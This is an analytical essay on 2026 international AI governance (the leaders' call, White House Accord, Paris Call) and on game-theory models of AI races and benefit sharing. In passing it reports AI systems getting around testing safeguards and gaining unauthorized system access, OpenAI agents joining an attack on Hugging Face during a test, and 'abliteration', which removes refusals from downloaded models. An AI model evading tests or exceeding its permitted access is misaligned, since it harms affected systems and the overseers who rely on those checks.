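Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), he also wanted companies, researchers and campaign groups to take part alongside governments. Switzerland had an interest in the question as the host of the next AI summit. Companies had mostly made their promises in separate documents at earlier summits, but in Paris, four months after Rösti spoke, they signed the same text as the governments.

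### The leaders' call of 21 September

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for tighter control of frontier AI during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting in New York. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The number of countries had risen to 21 a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

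The leaders wrote that they were acting now because capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces their text in full. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios of the White House had dismissed a concern with "speculative risks", but that argument was harder to make after the summer.

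The leaders made three demands:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
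- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The third demand revives risk thresholds, which ministers had raised in Seoul and then dropped. The September leaders suggested what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not define any thresholds either.

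The first demand is weaker than it looks because the leaders addressed it to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. Only a government can do that, and none of the leaders promised in the text to pass a law.

Their universal-benefit wording is also modest. They wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which only promises not to make inequality worse. Their demand for expertise in every region goes further, because a government that cannot evaluate a model has to rely on what other governments or the developer tell it.

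The list of supporters extends beyond rich democracies to countries such as Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and Bahrain. It also includes Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which are missing from the latest list of signatories to the 2025 Paris statement. Their absence evidently did not mean that they opposed international texts on AI, since they supported this much more demanding one.

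Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. France's absence was the most conspicuous, because Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had all joined. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented two days later, and cautioned against treating a missing signature as opposition. That caution proved justified in November, when President Macron published his own text, which cites the September call as groundwork. He may have wanted to lead an initiative rather than join one, or disliked the proposal for a new institution, which his text leaves out.

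The leaders had warned that development might outpace their ability to manage the risks, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Some campaigners wanted more. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded to the call with a statement urging pressure on AI companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop more capable ones (Brakel, 2026).

### The White House Accord

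Eight days later, on 29 September, Trump signed his administration's own agreement with the companies, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

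The Accord soon had deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call has a comparable deadline.

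This was a change from Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris in 2025. Vance had warned that large companies might want safety rules for their own benefit, and the White House was now agreeing safety measures with several of the largest. But the Accord is consistent with the administration's rejection of global governance, because it gives no role to the UN or to other governments, even though people worldwide use these companies' models.

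### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to do

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. It was the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the signatories declaring a shared interest in building AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The phrase combines the emphasis on safety at Bletchley with the emphasis on access in the 2025 Paris statement, but the signatories promise no money, computing power or training to make AI available to anyone. The Call's next sentence refers to progress "for our nations".

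Their three main commitments all concern safety. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text.

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want it to cover misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also want it to cover the risks of growing autonomy, "including loss of control", which governments had left out of both the 2025 Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository where anyone can compare them.

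Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training or while only their own staff are using it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have covered them.

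The third commitment is to share information and early warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, so company employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation.

"Commit" is a stronger verb than any that governments used at New Delhi, where they mostly took note of things. But the details weaken the commitments. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows outside testing would not have to change anything, and one that does not could argue that testing was inappropriate. The promise on shutdowns covers only operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

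The signatories acknowledge this last problem and mention "abliteration", a technique for altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download. "Safe" and "widely available to all" are hardest to combine for these models, and the signatories only recognise that the risk is important.

The passage on incident alerts is also cautious. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not say who would run such a mechanism or how quickly a company would have to report an incident.

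Governments make no firmer commitments about their own laws. They recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The European Commission had dropped its proposed liability law in February 2025, leaving a gap that the Paris Call does not require any government to fill.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power. She also notes that the text contains no shared limits on risk. This is a serious gap because even if evaluators published comparable results for every model, each company could still decide for itself whether the results were bad enough to stop.

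The Paris Call lists the earlier work it seeks to build on: the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI and its meeting in Evian, the companies' safety commitments from Seoul, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, and the leaders' call of the same week. It omits the UN dialogue and all the governments' declarations from the AI summits, even the one from the summit France hosted.

### Who signed the Paris Call

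The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had backed the September call. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, signed with them, along with four research and campaign groups. Hugging Face also signed, so both the victim of the July attack and the developer of the agents behind it support the Call.

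Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Stanciuc reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussion. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities, which can only be true if some participants made commitments without signing.

The objections that officials reportedly raised in 2025 do not easily explain the American absence. The Paris Call does not mention inclusion, sustainability or the environment, and it leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities". The US government gave no conclusive reason for its absence. It may have seen no need for a second agreement with companies it had already dealt with in September, or not wanted to share the task with other governments.

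#### The British position

The UK is missing from the Canadian list but appears on the Dutch government's list of nine countries, which also adds Japan and Sierra Leone. Canada and the Netherlands both date the signatures to 9 November. The Canadian page says that the Call is open to new endorsements and that the list "is being updated", so the Dutch list is probably the later one. The Dutch list may be incomplete, though, since it has nine companies rather than ten and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

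The British account of the meeting doesn't resolve the difference. In the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, thanks Macron and offers the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. The account doesn't mention signing, possibly because Downing Street published it about two hours before the Élysée posted the text. On balance, the UK very probably signed.

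If so, Britain signed a leaders' text on AI that the United States had declined, which Britain had been unwilling to do in February 2025. This gives some support to the official explanation for that earlier refusal, because the Paris Call has much more practical detail and covers national security much more fully. It is weaker evidence about Starmer's motives than it might seem, because Britain had a new prime minister and the summer's incidents had made a text on AI safety easier to defend in Washington.

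Britain was also working on its own agreements. On 13 October it renewed a partnership with Canada, under which the two countries' AI institutes will share information about frontier risks and explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In early December, leading developers agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", named after the Scottish house where King Charles had invited them to meet two months earlier. The signatories included Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on US-UK relations, drafted the principles. Google thus signed a general set of principles in Britain within a month of staying out of the Paris Call.

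The government's largest plan is for 2027, when the UK will hold the G20 presidency. Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI that year. By November he was promising that AI would be "at the top of the agenda" and that Britain would advance work on international standards, a more achievable aim than a global agreement. The United States, China and India all belong to the G20, and none signed the September call or the Paris Call. Britain would have to persuade them to accept something they had so far avoided, or settle for a text closer to the one from New Delhi.

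### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, dealt with each other directly. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

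Bessent went further than either account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Without a text, other governments cannot tell what the two sides accepted, and each side can later describe the agreement differently.

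The talks still covered military AI, which the broad declarations had avoided. In an emergency, an incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be more useful than a declaration with a hundred signatures, because most of the companies building the most capable models are in those two countries. But other countries have no part in the arrangement. If an American or Chinese model caused damage in Kenya, the Kenyan government would have no right to be told about it through that channel.

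### Guterres's deadline

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted an arrangement that included everyone. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the proposal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Independent oversight would go much further than the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, and the United States had opposed even those. The September leaders are more likely to support it, since they had already asked UN members to explore a new institution. Guterres will not be in office to pursue the idea, because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

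### Long lists and short ones

Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, in which governments promised almost nothing. About twenty backed the September call, which contained large demands, many of them addressed to companies or the UN. At most nine signed the Paris Call in its first two days, and those that did took on commitments themselves. The firmest dates of the autumn came from an agreement between one government and a handful of companies.

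Governments had already divided their work in this way at Bletchley, where only some of the declaration's signatories agreed on testing. But in 2026 the two kinds of text came from separate meetings. A country that joined the broad declaration in New Delhi had no particular reason to attend when a smaller group discussed safety in Paris.

The numbers exaggerate the pattern somewhat. India held its declaration back for a day to collect more names, while Macron invited about 50 people and published the result that evening. Both the September call and the Paris Call remain open, so their lists may grow. A text about safety can also attract many governments when its subject is narrow. That week, dozens of countries signed a French-led declaration on protecting children from AI, which few governments would want to explain refusing. The signatories included the United Arab Emirates, which is on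 neither list for the Paris Call (The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026)).

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set out its broad plans on 12 August 2026, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported. The plans came before the leaders' call, the White House Accord and the Paris Call, so the hosts have had to prepare while the summit's subject was changing. Rösti's remarks in July suggest that the hosts will give companies, researchers and campaign groups a substantial role, and that they want to focus on people rather than the technology.

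The Geneva summit will be harder to keep separate from the other negotiations because it falls in the middle of Britain's G20 presidency and five months before the deadline Guterres proposed. The Swiss will have to decide whether to seek a declaration that nearly every government can endorse, as India did, or build on the safety commitments that a few governments and companies made in Paris.

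## Whether universal-benefit wording can slow a race

For more than twenty years, some researchers have argued that rivals would have less reason to race if AI served everyone, because they would lose less by coming second. Simple models of a race support the argument, but only when each rival believes that the winner will share. In the summit declarations, governments express a hope that AI's benefits will reach everyone, but they do not promise anything to the loser of a race.

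### The argument for including everyone

The idea comes from work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and act on the wishes that people would then have in common.

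One of Yudkowsky's reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and who asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would refuse if they told him to follow the Qur'an. The most they could hope for was that he would take everyone's wishes into account, including those of Muslims, and they would have to accept that the same advice applied to them.

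Yudkowsky was unsure how far this argument went. It would not persuade anyone who simply wants to rule the world. He wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether even cautious projects would still have something to fight over. He also thought that making an AI keep to any goal at all was much harder than choosing the goal, and compared arguing about the goal to planning a victory party before winning the revolution.

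In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should benefit "all of humanity" and its developers should follow ethical ideals that most people accept. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives a reason to adopt such a principle early, which is that nobody yet knows who will lead and so who would have to give up the most. Sharing may also be easier than it sounds. Extra wealth usually improves people's lives less as they get richer, so a modest share of an enormous gain could satisfy most people.

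By the Bletchley summit in 2023, much of the uncertainty about who would lead, which had made sharing easier to support, was gone. The United States and China knew that they were among the leaders, and the United States was already restricting chip exports to protect its position. Most other signatories had little prospect of winning and could support sharing without giving anything up. One reader in the group's discussion had expected this, writing that everyone would favour the principle beforehand, but that a party with an advantage would be unlikely to share it with competitors.

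Yudkowsky's proposal is about what an AI is built to do, and Bostrom's is also about who gains from it. The declarations settle neither question. In New Delhi, governments said they believed that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits, but they did not ask any developer to build AI differently and did not say how to divide the gains.

### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

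A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at:

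s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is more than 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% when enmity is 1, 50% at 0.5, and zero at 0.25.

Lower enmity reduced the risk in every version of the model, whatever the teams knew about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggested several ways to lower it, such as sharing technology, merging projects and "agreeing to common aims". Signing a summit declaration could count as agreeing to common aims. But e in the formula represents the enmity that teams actually feel, so a written aim lowers it only if each team expects the others to act on that aim.

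The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought a model of this kind was probably too simple to fit reality well. Unlike governments, which race for security, companies race for customers, who may reward them for being careful. If safety helps a company compete, the race is less dangerous than the model implies, with or without a promise to share.

### A worked example

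Two rivals have an equal chance of winning. The winner gets 90 and the loser gets 10, so each can expect 50 if both are careful. If one cuts safety, its chance of winning rises to 60%, but there is a 5% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. It can then expect 95% × (60% × 90 + 40% × 10), which is 55.1. If both cut safety, their chances are equal again and the risk of disaster is 10%.

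| Winner's and loser's shares | What the rival does | Expected gain from being careful | Expected gain from cutting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | Is careful | 50 | 55.1 |
| 90 and 10 | Cuts safety | 39.9 | 45 |
| 55 and 45 | Is careful | 50 | 48.45 |
| 55 and 45 | Cuts safety | 46.55 | 45 |

With a 90–10 split, each side does better by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut it and end up with 45 each, although they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 55–45 split, each side does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other to be careful, only to share if it wins.

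The split does not have to be nearly equal. With these numbers, restraint starts to pay once the winner's share falls below about 63.

If the rivals do not believe a pledge to share, they still expect the 90–10 split and have the same reasons to cut safety. Partial belief may not be enough either. If the winner will either keep 90 or share 55–45, each rival has to think sharing is at least 77% likely before restraint is the better choice, so a pledge with an even chance of being kept would not change their behavior.

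#### Fear of disaster

Rivals can also have reason to be careful without a promise to share benefits. The example counts a disaster as zero for both sides, but if each rival counted it as a loss of more than 102, being careful would be the better choice even with a 90–10 split. Governments that warned of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley were therefore addressing the same problem as governments that promise to share benefits.

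*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of two states in which the harm from racing can exceed the benefits of winning, so pausing serves each state's own interests. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

#### Caring about being ahead

The example assumes that each rival cares only about its own gains. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by contrast, a state's security is its own capability minus some fraction of its opponent's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, even if its own capability stays the same.

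This weakens the case for sharing. If the two rivals in the example cared only about their lead over each other, they would still benefit from cutting safety under a 55–45 split, because a disaster would leave them level and they would not count that as a loss. The split still discourages cutting safety if each rival subtracts less than about 45% of the other's gain from its own. How much sharing can achieve between the United States and China therefore depends on how much each minds the other doing well, and the American aim of "global dominance" suggests that the United States minds a good deal.

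### What later models add

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that fear of disaster can stop a race that has already begun. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. The leader pays the development cost and gets most of the prize, but a disaster harms both players equally, whichever of them causes it. Because the harm from a disaster is the same for leader and follower, it doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Each player therefore deploys too early, however terrible the disaster would be.

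Tan's conclusion differs from the worked example's because a careful rival in the example makes a disaster less likely, whereas a player who waits in Tan's model leaves the other to deploy an equally dangerous AI. The example's assumption is more realistic if one side's restraint makes the world safer, and Tan's is more realistic if that restraint only changes who causes the disaster.

Sharing works in both cases. Tan calculates the smallest share for the follower that would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together:

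S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

Here π is the probability that the AI is safe, D is each player's loss from a disaster and I is the cost of development. If development costs 100, each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster and the AI is 90% likely to be safe, the leader deploys once the prize is worth about 111, although the players would do better to wait until it is worth 333. Giving the follower a third of the prize removes this difference. The necessary share rises with the loss from a disaster but never reaches a half. Tan expects a voluntary pause to fail because it does not change these payoffs.

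Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a race comes from the contest for the prize. In the main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common limit on the computing power each company uses for research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The companies hurry both because they are competing for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

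Gan acknowledges that these numbers are illustrative. Gan assumed a speed at which companies race, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that speed. The results still give a reason to doubt that audits alone would slow companies down. Gan argues that the White House Accord could reduce risk by improving safety work, but that each company would still gain as much from speeding up as before.

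Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest, with no agreement to share profits. Safety research advances at a steady speed in their model, and both companies face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on how dangerous that is:

- **Low danger.** Racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
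- **Intermediate danger.** Racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.
- **High danger.** Racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

A public declaration is most likely to slow a race in the intermediate range, where it might persuade both sides to expect restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

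They also find that restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide their progress, because a company can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found instead that knowing more about each other's capabilities generally makes teams take more risks. But teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, while companies in the newer model can keep responding to each other, as real companies and governments can. This favours the argument for transparency.

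#### Sharing the technology itself

Chinese officials, Modi and the signatories of the 2025 Paris statement all presented open AI as a way of sharing the technology. Researchers disagree about how openness affects a race. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought that openness about source code and scientific results could make the competition closer, leaving the leader too little time for safety. Openness about a project's goals seemed to him more clearly beneficial. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow down.

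Bostrom's worry seems closer to current practice, since companies publish some results late and keep others private. Gan recognises that this limits the finding. Partial openness can help a trailing company catch up while the leader still has reason to hurry.

### Making a promise to share believable

The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. Companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. Tan considers a similar treaty between countries, which would redistribute the gains and guarantee something to whoever came second. Bostrom's reason for acting early also supports committing in advance, because a company that is unsure of winning may want its rivals to be bound as well.

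The main difficulty with a promise to share benefits is enforcement. If winning brought overwhelming military and economic power, as Tan assumes, nobody could force the winner to keep it. The promise is therefore hardest to believe in the race where it is needed most. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing among the ways to reduce racing between nations, but suggests soft commitments because hard ones are "likely technically infeasible".

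Tan makes a related proposal for safety, in which a developer would place money with an independent custodian before deploying a powerful AI and lose it if it deployed the AI without a safety certificate. A similar deposit could support a promise to share, because the money would be out of the developer's hands before anyone won. But it would have to be very large to matter. Tan admits that a deposit big enough to remove the incentive to deploy too early would be twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which nobody could pay.

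Smaller transfers made now could give other countries some evidence that a leader means to share. The $400 million for Current AI and the American financing that Kratsios announced in New Delhi are both more persuasive than a sentence in a declaration. But neither has much effect on the incentives in these models, which depend on what the rival expects to get. The United States is racing China, not Kenya or Chile, and a promise to everyone can still leave out China, the country whose restraint matters most. Washington offers its help to countries that buy American technology, while keeping its best chips from Chinese companies.

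### Cheap talk

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and binds nobody. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want compatible things. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both benefit if one signals which way to turn, and neither has a reason to lie.

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to lie. In the worked example, a rival that intends to keep the 90 does best if the other side believes its promise to share and stays careful, because the rival can then cut safety and expect 55.1. It would make the promise whether or not it was sincere, so the other side learns nothing from hearing it.

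Signing a summit declaration must have some drawback, or the Trump administration would have had no reason to refuse in Paris. But its reported objections were to wording other than the universal-benefit phrases. Governments with very different plans were all willing to sign under "for the good of all", so a signature there reveals little about what a government plans to do.

### Why governments sign non-binding texts

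Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. Governments use treaties to make their promises more believable, by staking their national reputation on keeping them. They choose informal agreements partly to put less of that reputation at risk. They can also reach informal agreements quickly and quietly, without ratification, and change or abandon them later. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal agreement.

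The summit declarations fit this account only partly. Governments can agree on them quickly and abandon them easily, but they publish them as widely as possible. The declarations' vague wording makes them flexible. Later researchers have been puzzled that governments so often leave out monitoring, which would make their promises more credible. Part of the reason must be that monitoring also makes a broken promise more embarrassing.

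A Cold War case that Lipson describes shows how much the content of an informal agreement matters. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a vague statement of "Basic Principles" for US-Soviet relations. It wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence, and the political scientist Alexander George called parts of it "a pseudoagreement". The Bletchley Declaration carried a similar risk, because China and the United States could read "for the good of all" very differently.

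The other case is SALT II, a treaty on nuclear weapons that the United States never ratified. Ronald Reagan criticised it, but in 1981 his administration said it "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union also held back, and he repeated the commitment in 1985 while accusing the Soviets of violations. Each government could compare the other's missiles with specific limits, whereas the New Delhi Declaration contains almost nothing that a government could use to check whether another was honouring it.

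#### Expectations

A non-binding text can provide a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. This could help in the intermediate case of Fudenberg and Koh, where restraint is stable once both sides expect it. But the text has to be specific. A rival can know what to expect from "pause when a model can evade human oversight", but not from "shared by humanity". The ministers in Seoul came closest to such specific wording when they hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk, but the Paris statement did not include any.

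#### Reputation

Governments can cite a declaration to criticize a government that signed it, but the signatory's reputation is at risk only if they can show that it broke a commitment. At the UN in 2024, Fu Cong cited China's AI resolution to argue against American investment restrictions, but the paragraph he cited was too general to prove his point.

#### Institutions

Vague texts sometimes lead to firmer agreements. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on the exploration of space, and four years later governments wrote many of its principles into the Outer Space Treaty. According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, the treaty declared space the "province of all mankind". The United States and the Soviet Union were still racing to the Moon at the time.

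The Outer Space Treaty did not stop the race to the Moon, and American astronauts landed in 1969. But it prohibited countries from claiming territory in space, including the Moon, so the United States and the Soviet Union reduced what the winner stood to gain before either had won. The rule was binding, violations would have been visible, and neither country gave up much it could have used at the time. AI already earns companies large sums and has military uses, so the leaders in AI would be giving up more.

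The AI summits have also produced institutions, including the network of safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report. These could make restraint easier by giving rivals a shared view of the danger, but they do nothing to divide the gains from AI.

### Talk of a race

Race framing could do harm even when it is inaccurate, if a rival's expectations matter. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, called the idea of an arms race between the United States and China "a self-fulfilling prophecy" (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). In a 2026 anthology from the Bennett School at Cambridge, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné,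 envoys for the Paris summit, rejected race framing altogether and wanted AI policy to concentrate on public benefit.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials who found falling behind unacceptable might then tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

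Universal-benefit wording may do less good than race framing does harm. When a government says it intends to win, its rivals can see the chip controls and data centres that support the claim, but they have seen little comparable evidence of sharing. A declaration could still help a little by giving officials who oppose a race something to cite at home, although no source documents a case of this changing a decision.

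### Three readings of the summit record

Scholars and think tanks have interpreted the summits in three broad ways. They disagree partly because some take consensus to mean shared wording, others shared commitments, and others shared institutions.

#### A consensus that eroded

The evidence for erosion is strongest for safety. In 2023 governments met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI and resolved to study them together. The 2026 summit in New Delhi drew 300,000 people, and its declaration omitted the word "safety". Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and IAPS described the promises companies made there as a retreat from those they had made in Seoul. On this reading, governments were moving towards common limits but turned back as they came to value AI more for growth and power.

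One reply is that safety and universal benefit are different things. The universal-benefit wording survived in New Delhi, where far more governments endorsed it than at Bletchley. Safety work also continued outside the declarations. Brookings notes that the renamed American institute still convenes the international network of safety institutes, and that under federal guidance from April 2025, agencies are to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

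#### A consensus that was always thin

Others think there was little to erode. The United States tightened its chip controls two weeks before signing at Bletchley, and the declaration required neither side to change its plans. Tasioulas and colleagues wrote that the Paris summit "served to demonstrate the absence of a unified democratic consensus" on regulating AI. If so, the refusals in Paris revealed a disagreement that earlier texts had concealed. The models of cheap talk support this view, since governments with opposing aims can all sign a phrase that doesn't bind them.

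A thin agreement can still be real, because the United States and China could share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe without agreeing about who should benefit from AI. In several of the models, that interest is enough to produce restraint. Tasioulas and colleagues were also writing about regulation among democracies, which is a much more demanding test than whether governments as different as China and the United States could agree on anything.

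#### A consensus split among several forums

A third reading is that governments moved their cooperation to venues that suited it better. Brookings describes a reporting framework for AI developers that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The OECD runs the framework, introduced it at the Paris summit and is working on a second version. China holds the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. IAPS saw the BRICS summit that India was due to host as an opportunity for more structured cooperation among developing countries. Singapore is to host a scientific meeting on safety research. Judging cooperation by the summit declarations alone would miss most of this activity.

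Dividing the work among several forums succeeds only if together they cover all of it. The White House signed a safety accord with companies, developing countries discuss access at the UN, and Washington and Beijing talk privately about incidents. None of these forums has produced an agreement between the two leading countries to both limit the danger and share the gains with each other. Some of the forums are also weaker than they sound. IAPS doubted that UN agencies could keep pace with AI, and noted that China's representative in New Delhi promoted the Shanghai conference without mentioning the new organisation.
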